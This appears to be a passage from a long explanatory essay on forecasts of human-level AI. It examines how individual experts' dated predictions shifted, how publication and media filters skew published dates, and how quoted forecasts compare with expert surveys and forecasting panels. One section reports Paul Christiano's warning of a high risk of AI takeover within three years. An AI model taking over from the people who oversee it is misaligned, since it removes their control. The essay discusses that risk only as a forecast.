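| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | His median after joining OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Public statement |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Public statement |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published forecast |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | A reported shift of about 1.5 years |

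For the two earliest entries, even Kokotajlo's own group, AI Futures Project, had only a probability for 2040 and worked out what median it "maybe" implied. The November 2020 entry is about a point of no return, which could come before or after AGI. The 2025 reversal is better documented, since Kokotajlo announced it at the time and gave his reasons, including a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

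When Voss's article in October described Kokotajlo as pushing AGI back, the January figure was also nine months old, and he had spent the year moving his forecast earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, because of faster progress on long coding tasks and an impressive new model from Anthropic. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep using to write software even if the alternative were laying off all its software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter again.

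A month later the gap had widened further. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. That range seems to cover differences among the authors, so neither end can safely be quoted as Kokotajlo's own estimate.

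At the end of November, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo saw a higher than 50% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel also summarized him as expecting superintelligence "next year". The first remark is more useful to record because it comes with a probability, though a headline writer would choose the second. The other guest, Ege Erdil, put the chance of such AI before 2029 at around 20%, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

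### Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine

In 1970 *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting a machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Writers have used the line ever since to show how wrong AI experts can be. Minsky reportedly said that the magazine had misquoted him.

Neither the quotation nor Minsky's denial is strong evidence of what he said. The quotation comes from a journalist's article in *Life*, not from anything Minsky published. He had a reason to disown a forecast that had failed so badly, and he may also have misremembered the conversation. The reporter's notes would be the best evidence, followed by a similar estimate in Minsky's own writing from those years. Without either, a careful writer can say only that *Life* attributed the forecast to Minsky and that he reportedly rejected it.

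The quotation is weak support for claims about experts in general, even if *Life* got every word right. Two years later, most of the people Michie polled in London expected to wait fifty years or more.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September 2026, "AGI has arrived." He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) quotes the whole post, which does not define AGI. 澎湃新闻 reported that Hassabis still put AGI years away in both June and October.

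Huang had made a similar claim in March, but that time he was answering a question that defined AGI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposes a test he calls perhaps "ridiculous", which is whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asks whether that is five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang answers, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

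He then qualified his answer, pointing out that Fridman had asked for a billion dollars but hadn't said the company must last. An AI might make a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before the business folded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fortune (2026) called Fridman's test a very unusual measure of AGI. Quoted without the test and the explanation, his answer sounds like a claim that machines have matched the human mind, when he meant only that an AI might get lucky with an app.

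On an earnings call on 26 August, Huang said that "for many tasks" AGI had already been achieved, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". On 1 September, TechRadar published an opinion column titled *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. The post on X followed five days later. Anyone who saw only the column or only the post would have a firm but misleading idea of Huang's position.

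TechSpot correctly dates the podcast to March and treats September's post as a repeat. But 程 confuses the two claims, placing the podcast answer on 6 September as a reply to a plain question about how many years away AGI was. This gets both the date and the event wrong. Readers would suppose that Huang had looked at Astra and judged it to be AGI in the ordinary sense, but the podcast came out more than five months before Astra did.

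Huang and Hassabis use "AGI" to mean different things, so their statements don't necessarily conflict. Hassabis means an AI with every cognitive ability of the human mind, and Huang's remarks in March and August fall well short of claiming that today's systems have reached that. Nothing in Hassabis's forecasts rules out an AI that makes a hit app today. The two may still disagree about how fast AI will improve, but "now" and "two to three years" are answers to separate questions and don't measure that disagreement.

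### Paul Christiano's three years

In November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, but he gave no date for AGI and put no number on "high". A takeover requires AI capable of one, so the chance that such AI exists within three years must be at least as large as the chance of a takeover. Suppose that by "high risk" he meant 20%. He might think there is an 80% chance of capable AI by then and a 25% chance that it takes over if it exists. Or he might think there is only a 25% chance of capable AI and an 80% chance that it then takes over. Both combinations give a 20% risk of takeover, but his median date for capable AI would fall within the three years in the first case and after them in the second.

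His other remarks point towards an early date. He predicted very rapid progress very soon and a potential takeover within six to twelve months in a podcast recorded with Patel that month, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is consistent with the three years, because a danger can begin within a year, be fairly small at first, and add up to a high risk over three.

Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano wanted developers to pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security were in much better shape. Christiano was describing where the current course leads, in the hope that people would change it. If they do pause and 2029 passes without a takeover, that should not count as a failed prediction.

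## Why published predictions differ from typical expert opinion

Published predictions can give readers the wrong idea of what experts think because of how those predictions are selected. First, someone has to become an AI researcher, form a view about timelines and decide to share it. Then a journalist has to call that person rather than a colleague, an editor has to keep the remark, and other writers have to repeat it. If people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to get through any of these stages, published dates will be earlier than typical expert opinion, even when everyone is honest and every quotation is accurate and correctly understood.

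AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect published predictions to be earlier than typical expert opinion. One is about who enters the field, two are about who has a motive to speak, and two are about statements that AI will *not* arrive by some date, which are easily overlooked.

### Who enters the field and who speaks

People who think AI has a great future are more likely to make a career of it, so AI researchers are probably more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders. For the same reason, researchers who work directly on AGI should be more optimistic than other AI researchers. In the MIRI dataset, the median date in statements since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats that gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the effect of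 selection. The effect could be much smaller, because AGI researchers may know something that other AI researchers don't.

A survey of AI researchers can't remove this bias, because people who were too sceptical to enter the field aren't surveyed. The survey may describe expert opinion correctly, but that opinion may itself be too optimistic. Published statements also overrepresent AGI researchers, the most optimistic subfield. Of the 41 statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from all other AI researchers, a much larger group.

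Most researchers never publish a date. AI Impacts suggests that people mostly state beliefs they think others don't share, and gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". A researcher who agrees with everyone else about timelines has little reason to publish a prediction. This favours unusually early and unusually late dates, which makes the field look more divided than it is, but not necessarily more optimistic.

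Worry about AI, on the other hand, clearly makes early predictions more likely to be published. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about its dangers than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to want the book. Hardly any publications from the field's first decades discussed how soon human-level AI would come, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, raises the possibility that sceptics had less motive to write about it.

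Michie's 1972 poll allows a rough comparison between published predictions and wider expert opinion. AI Impacts found that all six pre-1980 predictions in the MIRI dataset implied a wait of less than thirty years. Only 27% of the sixty-odd researchers who answered Michie expected human-level AI within twenty years, though he offered them no option between twenty and fifty. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that the people Michie polled were more pessimistic than the six who had volunteered a date. Six predictions are very few, but they include some of the most famous in the history of AI.

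### Predictions that AI will not arrive

A denial that AI will arrive by 2029 looks less like a prediction than like a comment on somebody else's. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine must convince human judges, who can communicate with it only by text, that it is a person. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists Kapor as the "predictor" and Kurzweil as the "challenger". The MIRI dataset nevertheless counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and not by Kapor, so it included only the earlier forecast, although the two men had equally definite opinions about 2029.

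The dataset also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years, from a group whose members apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers recorded everyone who chose the first option as predicting a 70-year wait and ignored the rest. If the question had mentioned 30 years instead, the same people would have supplied 30-year predictions.

A careful compiler can avoid that mistake by also recording denials, as AI Impacts has tried to do, but can't record predictions that people never stated. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, since it would be part of the world they are describing, and the other five will leave it out. The median expectation of all ten is 2050. If we place each prediction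 in the middle of its decade, the median of the five published predictions is 2025, even though nobody has exaggerated.

The size of that error depends on the period the books cover. If they had been about 2100, all ten authors would have had a reason to mention AI, and there would have been no bias. Discussions of the next five or ten years are therefore an especially poor guide to typical expert opinion on timelines.

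### Whom journalists ask and what they print

News coverage relies on very few experts. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in the UK and the 150 most-cited in the US, up to September 2019. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the 150 received none. The ten's work attracted less than a tenth of the group's citations, so they were not the field's leading researchers by academic standards.

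Industry ties predicted mentions better than anything else the study measured. The 16% of specialists with such ties received 65% of the mentions. Technology companies' large press offices may explain some of this, but these companies also like to hire researchers who are already famous.

Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they go back to people who reply quickly and speak well, because finding a new source takes time and may produce nothing usable. Some admitted to taking quotations from other outlets' articles. One appearance in the news therefore tends to lead to more, and seventy of a hundred collected quotations may come from the same ten people.

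It's less clear that this makes published dates earlier, because the study counted mentions of every kind, not just predictions. Company leaders do often give near dates, and *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing. But Ng and LeCun both worked for large technology companies while saying that human-level AI was far off. It's safer to conclude only that a few people's opinions are counted many times, whether they expect human-level AI soon or not.

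Editors then choose which remarks to publish. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, coverage rose tenfold, focused more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage emphasises caution more than coverage elsewhere does, largely because North American news is more negative in general. Neither study looked at predicted dates, but an editor who wants a story about danger has more reason to quote a researcher who expects human-level AI in three years than one who expects it in sixty.

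The 1970 *Life* article that quoted Minsky's "three to eight years" printed several views, but as others repeated the story, the earliest date became the famous one. According to Muehlhauser, the reporter had checked the figure with other AI researchers. Many of them thought it too optimistic, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. The article also mentioned computer scientists who dismissed the whole subject. Its reporting was so unreliable that none of these remarks is safe evidence of what anyone believed.

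### Martin Ford's eighteen guesses

We can rarely compare the predictions people publish under their names with those they keep private, but Martin Ford's interviews for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) allow a small comparison. Ford asked 23 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Ng, by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. Five declined to guess. Of the 18 who answered, 16 asked to stay anonymous, and only Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200) gave their dates on the record.

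Those two dates were the earliest and latest of all 18. The anonymous guesses ran from 2036 to 2188, and more than half of the 18 fell between 2068 and 2118. The median was about 2093 with or without Kurzweil and Brooks. Their two dates are 171 years apart, and the midpoint between them is about 2115, two decades later than the median.

The press emphasized the contrast between Kurzweil and Brooks. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) opened with Kurzweil's date and Brooks's dismissal of it, and placed much of the rest of the field somewhere between them. That was true, but it gave no indication of where between them those researchers fell. The Verge (2018) led with the average prediction, 2099, which was much more informative.

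Ford told The Verge that those who chose shorter time frames were probably worried about being held to them. This could explain why the people who guessed 2036, 2038 and 2040 wanted anonymity, but not why the other 13 did. They all expected to wait at least 50 years, so they had little reason to worry about still being alive when the date passed. Perhaps they didn't want to attach their names to a number they considered close to arbitrary. Kurzweil and Brooks had already published dated predictions, so neither had much to lose by being named.

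Some experts think nobody can give a useful date. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, told Ford that AGI needs conceptual breakthroughs, which don't follow from bigger datasets or faster machines. He recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. When pressed, Russell would say he expected AGI within his children's lifetime. That answer is hard to fit into a list of predicted years, so such lists tend to leave out the most uncertain experts.

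Ford's results also show that famous researchers don't always give early dates. He noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050, about half a century earlier than his group's average. He suggested to The Verge that older researchers were more pessimistic because they had lived through the field's disappointments. But AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait in the MIRI dataset. Ford picked his interviewees himself, and a different 23 might have given quite different answers.

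### How far apart the extremes should be

Reporters often look for one optimist and one sceptic. To calculate how misleading that is, suppose that twenty researchers each give a median estimate of the wait for human-level AI, and that these estimates follow a log-normal distribution centred on 25 years. Suppose also that the log standard deviation is 0.8, about the spread of Ford's 18 guesses. About half of the researchers would then give a wait between 15 and 43 years.

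The typical earliest answer is the wait *t* for which there is a 50% chance that all twenty researchers give a longer one. Each researcher must then have a 0.5^(1/20), or 96.6%, chance of exceeding *t*. On a normal curve, that point lies 1.82 standard deviations below the middle, so the wait is 25 × e^(−0.8 × 1.82), or about 6 years. The same calculation for the typical latest answer gives 25 × e^(0.8 × 1.82), or about 108 years.

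An article that quotes the two extremes would report that experts expect human-level AI in anything from six years to more than a century. This would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that half the group expects human-level AI in 15 to 43 years. Averaging the two extremes doesn't help, because it gives 57 years, more than twice the group's median.

The extremes also depend on how many people there are to choose from.

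| Researchers in the group | Typical earliest wait | Median wait | Typical latest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 years | 25 years | 62 years |
| 20 | 6 years | 25 years | 108 years |
| 200 | 3 years | 25 years | 217 years |
| 2,000 | Under 2 years | 25 years | 377 years |

If a field grows from 200 researchers to 2,000, somebody will probably make a more startling prediction than anyone made before, even if the typical researcher's opinion hasn't changed. A record-breaking forecast is therefore weak evidence that experts are changing their minds.

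The table reflects expert opinion less accurately at the late end than at the early end. If the answers Ford collected followed a log-normal curve with the same median and spread, the latest would typically be about 310 years away, but it was 182. People who think AGI is centuries away may prefer to say "never" or decline to answer.

### Reasons to keep an early date quiet

Some filters favor late dates instead. A researcher who predicts AGI in five years will probably still be working when the five years are up, and may look foolish if wrong, a risk that someone who predicts fifty years avoids. AI Impacts knew of no compelling reason why late dates should get more publicity, except that very late ones can be surprising, but it seems to have given too little weight to the risk of embarrassment.

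According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers learned from the failed optimism of the 1960s to guard against overclaiming. In 1984, when businesses were again enthusiastic about AI, senior researchers held a panel discussion to warn that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. This could be because most researchers expected a very long wait, or because some had earlier dates in mind and thought it unwise to say so.

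Fear of feeding hype still discourages some researchers from publishing predictions, particularly academics who dislike the companies' claims. Researchers who think AGI is both near and dangerous have another reason to hold back, because a public forecast might frighten people or encourage competitors to race. Others may expect AGI to take a long time but feel too uncertain about their timelines to state them.

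The balance between these pressures has probably changed. Predicting an early date could once have damaged a researcher's reputation, but early dates are now common among prominent researchers, so "decades away" is the surprising prediction. The tendency to publish unusual opinions once favoured optimists such as Kurzweil, but it may now favour sceptics such as Ng.

### Measuring the gap

AI Impacts tried to measure the overall distortion by comparing surveys with volunteered statements from similar groups, since arguments about filters can't establish its size or even its direction. These filters should affect surveys much less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymity removes both the risk of embarrassment and the chance of attention.

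In the table, a positive difference means that the survey gave a later date than the statements did.

| Survey | Main participants | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 years |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 years |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
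| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 years |

AI Impacts describes the difference as "on the order of a decade" in its account of the MIRI dataset and as "less than a decade" in its discussion of publication biases. In a separate summary, it says that surveys gave dates roughly zero to two decades later, and calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous". The table can support any of these descriptions. The four rows with a numerical difference average just under ten years. If we count the three "in range" rows as no difference, the average falls to between five and six years and the median is zero.

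The largest figure, for the Bainbridge survey, depends heavily on which median date is used for comparison. AI Impacts compared the participants with people in the MIRI dataset who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, and used 2062 as that group's median. Elsewhere in the same analysis, it gives 2101 as the median for the group's statements since 2000, of which there were only six. The 2062 median may include older statements. If we use 2101, the survey's date is 16 years *earlier* than that of the statements, and the average of the four numerical rows drops from almost ten years to zero.

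Other rows have problems too. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes 21 participants, connected with a conference on AGI, who were probably "highly selected for being optimistic". The Kruel rows come from the writer Alexander Kruel's 2011 and 2012 interviews, which AI Impacts counted as both surveys and statements, making the two sides of the comparison more alike than they should be. Muehlhauser attributes 23 of the 65 forecasts in the collection to these interviews, so more than a third of the supposedly volunteered predictions were answers to someone's questions. He attributes another 18 to a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s. The people who compiled the collection had links to the same circle, and might have found quite different predictions if their contacts had been machine-learning researchers.

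The table may understate the gap. The survey dates are often people's actual median years, but some of the statements say only that AI will exist by a certain date, and the speaker may have thought it likely well before then. Recording such a statement under that date makes the volunteered predictions look less optimistic than they were.

The evidence is also old. The original collection dates from 2012, and AI Impacts (2015) last updated its discussion of publication biases in September 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT and GPT-4 led Hinton and Bengio to cut decades from their estimates. A ten-year gap was modest when the typical forecast was thirty or forty years away, but it can't apply unchanged to forecasts of two or three years.

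Publication filters affect which researchers we hear from, so a ten-year adjustment should apply to what we assume about the researchers we haven't heard from, not to a single quotation. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. He presumably meant it, and changing his estimate to twelve to thirteen years would attribute to him a forecast he didn't make.

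## How quotations compare with surveys and forecasting panels

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers still quote the line to show how overconfident the field once was. Michie's 1972 poll suggests that few of Simon's colleagues shared his view.

In 1972, Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, how far off "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the answers. Nobody chose five years, 1 chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. The table labels these numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts. If so, 71% of those who answered expected to wait more than twenty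 years. Simon's deadline of 1985 was thirteen years away. Only one person chose an option that fell before it, and even if everyone who chose twenty years thought it might happen sooner, fewer than a third could have agreed with him.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that the typical respondent in 1972 also expected a longer wait than respondents in most later surveys. Anyone who knew only Simon's sentence would have misjudged what the field expected.

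### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. For the 2023 survey, the team tried to reach everyone who had published at six venues the year before. It found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (a 15% response rate). The 2022 survey covered two venues and received 738 responses (17%).

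To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to a random subset of participants. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, which is about every *task*, and 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
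| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

The two dates are about seventy years apart, although they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were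 explicitly about feasibility alone.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, makes that last misreading. It describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is the opposite of what the question said. It also gave 2047 as the most recent estimate from a large expert survey, although the answers behind it were two and a half years old.

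AI Impacts' fourth survey, in December 2024, reached more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, as about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had said 27 years, or 2050, so the estimate had, if anything, moved later. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. The 2054 figure is for one mathematical milestone and shouldn't be quoted as a date for HLMI.

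### How thousands of answers become one date

The 2047 figure comes from a two-step calculation, and each step involves a choice. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis with different choices to see how much they affected the result.

The first step turns each person's three answers into a curve. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers. These curves can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match all three answers exactly, and the overall result hardly changed.

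The second step combines the curves, and the result depends heavily on the method. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski preferred the median. An example with five hypothetical researchers shows the difference.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2040 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
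| Chance of HLMI by 2100 | 30% | 85% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 82% | 95% |

A few enthusiasts pull the mean up in the near term and one holdout pulls it down later, so the mean curve starts rising earlier and flattens out later than the median curve. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data for every milestone he plotted.

Adamczewski also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, since they seem to describe much the same event. With both changes, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So the same answers can support a headline date of 2047 or 2073. He doesn't insist on the later date, and rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

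He is much surer that reports should show how widely people disagreed. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He also found evidence that people had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the full-automation date. Surveys are therefore subject to publication filters too, because researchers may sample opinion fairly but somebody still chooses which of their numbers to repeat.

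### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is smaller, with more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, plus 60 superforecasters. In results published in June 2026, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

The institute uses its own definition of AGI for the milestone, which covers only desk work and has a limit on cost. It asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists. A panelist should therefore answer 2043 if they expect AGI in 2040 but think their colleagues will take three years to agree that it exists.

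Asking people to predict the panel's opinion had already caused a problem in the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute announced that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance. But the answer is a vote share, which can differ from a probability. In an election, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. An expert who was certain of a mixed outcome, with 23% of the panel choosing the rapid scenario, would have answered 23%, and so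 would one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it.

A reader pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

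Murphy and colleagues also compared their panel with the heads of AI companies, and concluded that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He also said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, but the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The jobs comparison is a little unfair, because Amodei said what could happen and the experts said what they thought most likely. Even so, a typical expert who shared his view of the technology probably wouldn't have forecast growth.

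The institute found no pattern of the panel's industry members siding with the company leaders. Of its 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about opinion inside those companies.

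The institute also surveys the public, who tend to expect slower progress. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

### Do eminent researchers answer differently?

People who prefer quotations to surveys sometimes argue that a great researcher's opinion is worth more than those of a thousand ordinary ones. That depends on whose predictions are more accurate, which is harder to check than whether their opinions differ. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for a difference in 2012 and 2013 by surveying four groups, one of which was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

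Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is much less demanding than the AI Impacts definition, although both are called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
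| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of about 550 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050, ten years later than the median for all respondents. (AI Impacts' summary of older surveys lists 2040 for them, which seems to be the overall figure copied into the wrong row.) But people from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of all replies and made the overall median earlier. The ordinary Greek researchers also said 2050, so early dates went with enthusiasm for AGI rather than a lack of citations.

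Twenty-nine people is a small sample, and the 71 who didn't reply may have thought differently. Müller and Bostrom emailed 17 of them again and pressed them to answer. Two did, and their median estimate was 25 years earlier than the group's. Two replies are too few to show what the rest thought, but they don't support the suspicion that the people who didn't reply were sceptics.

Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as researchers in general, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). This probably made little difference to the average forecast. Suppose a fifth of those invited were senior and expected HLMI ten years later than everyone else. At that participation rate, they would make up about 14% of respondents instead of 20%, and the average date would be only about seven months too early. Grace and colleagues found that seniority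 had little effect on answers to a different question, about the chance that HLMI leads to an extremely bad outcome.

In 2018, Ford's 18 prominent interviewees gave a median date of about 2093, much later than the median of 2061 from AI Impacts respondents two years earlier. The famous researchers quoted in the press in 2026 mostly give earlier dates than the experts on the LEAP panel. So prominent researchers aren't consistently earlier or later than other experts, and it's not safe to assume that the field's leaders privately agree with whichever of them is in the news.

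In the AI Impacts data, where respondents trained is a better predictor of their forecasts. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years sooner than the rest. None of the ten researchers whose statements appear in the earlier table took their first degree there.

### Where the quoted researchers fall

To place a speaker within a group, we need to know how far apart the members' own medians are. The LEAP panel's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range mainly describes how unsure a typical expert is, and doesn't mean that half of the experts have medians between those years.

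Adamczewski's tables of raw answers from 2023 show how much respondents differed from one another. The survey asked half of them for the number of years until they would give the milestone a 50% chance.

| Milestone | 15% gave this wait or a shorter one | Middle answer | 15% gave this wait or a longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 years (2030) | 20 years (2043) | 50 years (2073) |
| Full automation of labour | 20 years (2043) | 70 years (2093) | 200 years (2223) |

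Legg told Patel in the same year that he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. That would put him among the earliest 15% of survey respondents on HLMI. His position is probably less extreme than that, because he was predicting a system that can do ordinary mental tasks, while HLMI must also do physical work such as plumbing, at a lower price than human workers.

Bengio's August 2023 statement is unusually easy to compare with survey answers because it included a probability. His 90% confidence in a wait of 5 to 20 years implies at least a 90% chance by 2043. The median survey respondent didn't reach 90% until 2073, so fewer than half could have been as confident as he was.

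Whether Ng's estimate looks late depends on how the survey asked its question. In 2023 Ng, a well-known sceptic, said human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, which is later than the middle answer of 20 years in the table. But the survey asked the other half of the respondents for the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, and their middle answer was a 50% chance within 40 years. Ng's estimate would have been typical of that group.

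Brooks's date of 2200 is far outside the usual range for HLMI, but it is just too early to be among the latest 15% for full automation of labour. His predictions are mostly about robots coping with the physical world, so the second comparison may be fairer.

For statements made in 2026, the LEAP panel is the better comparison. Ng's "decades" means 2046 at the earliest, close to the expert median of 2050. Hassabis's two to three years is about two decades earlier than that median. Hinton's ten years and Karpathy's decade, which he gave in late 2025, are also well before it, and even the latest year in Sutskever's range, 2045, is earlier. The definitions don't match exactly, but Hassabis's is at least as demanding as LEAP's, apart from LEAP's limit on cost. Most of these well-known researchers therefore predict earlier dates than the typical expert on the panel, and Ng, whom the press presents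 as the dissenter, is closest to the median. This fits AI Impacts' older finding that dates people volunteer tend to be somewhat earlier than those they give in surveys.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof and several major model releases. The HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys once moved thirteen years in about fourteen months, so Hassabis's October forecast may be less unusual among experts now than it would have been in May.

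Some statements can't be compared with survey or panel forecasts at all. Amodei said that powerful AI was *possibly* one to two years away, which is compatible with almost any median. Bengio's 2025 estimate of five years depended on a trend continuing. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that can replace a company's research staff in 2027, but that is one occupation, and LEAP's AGI has to master every mainly non-physical one. Huang's "now" was about a start-up that might go out of business.

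### Are surveys any better than quotations?

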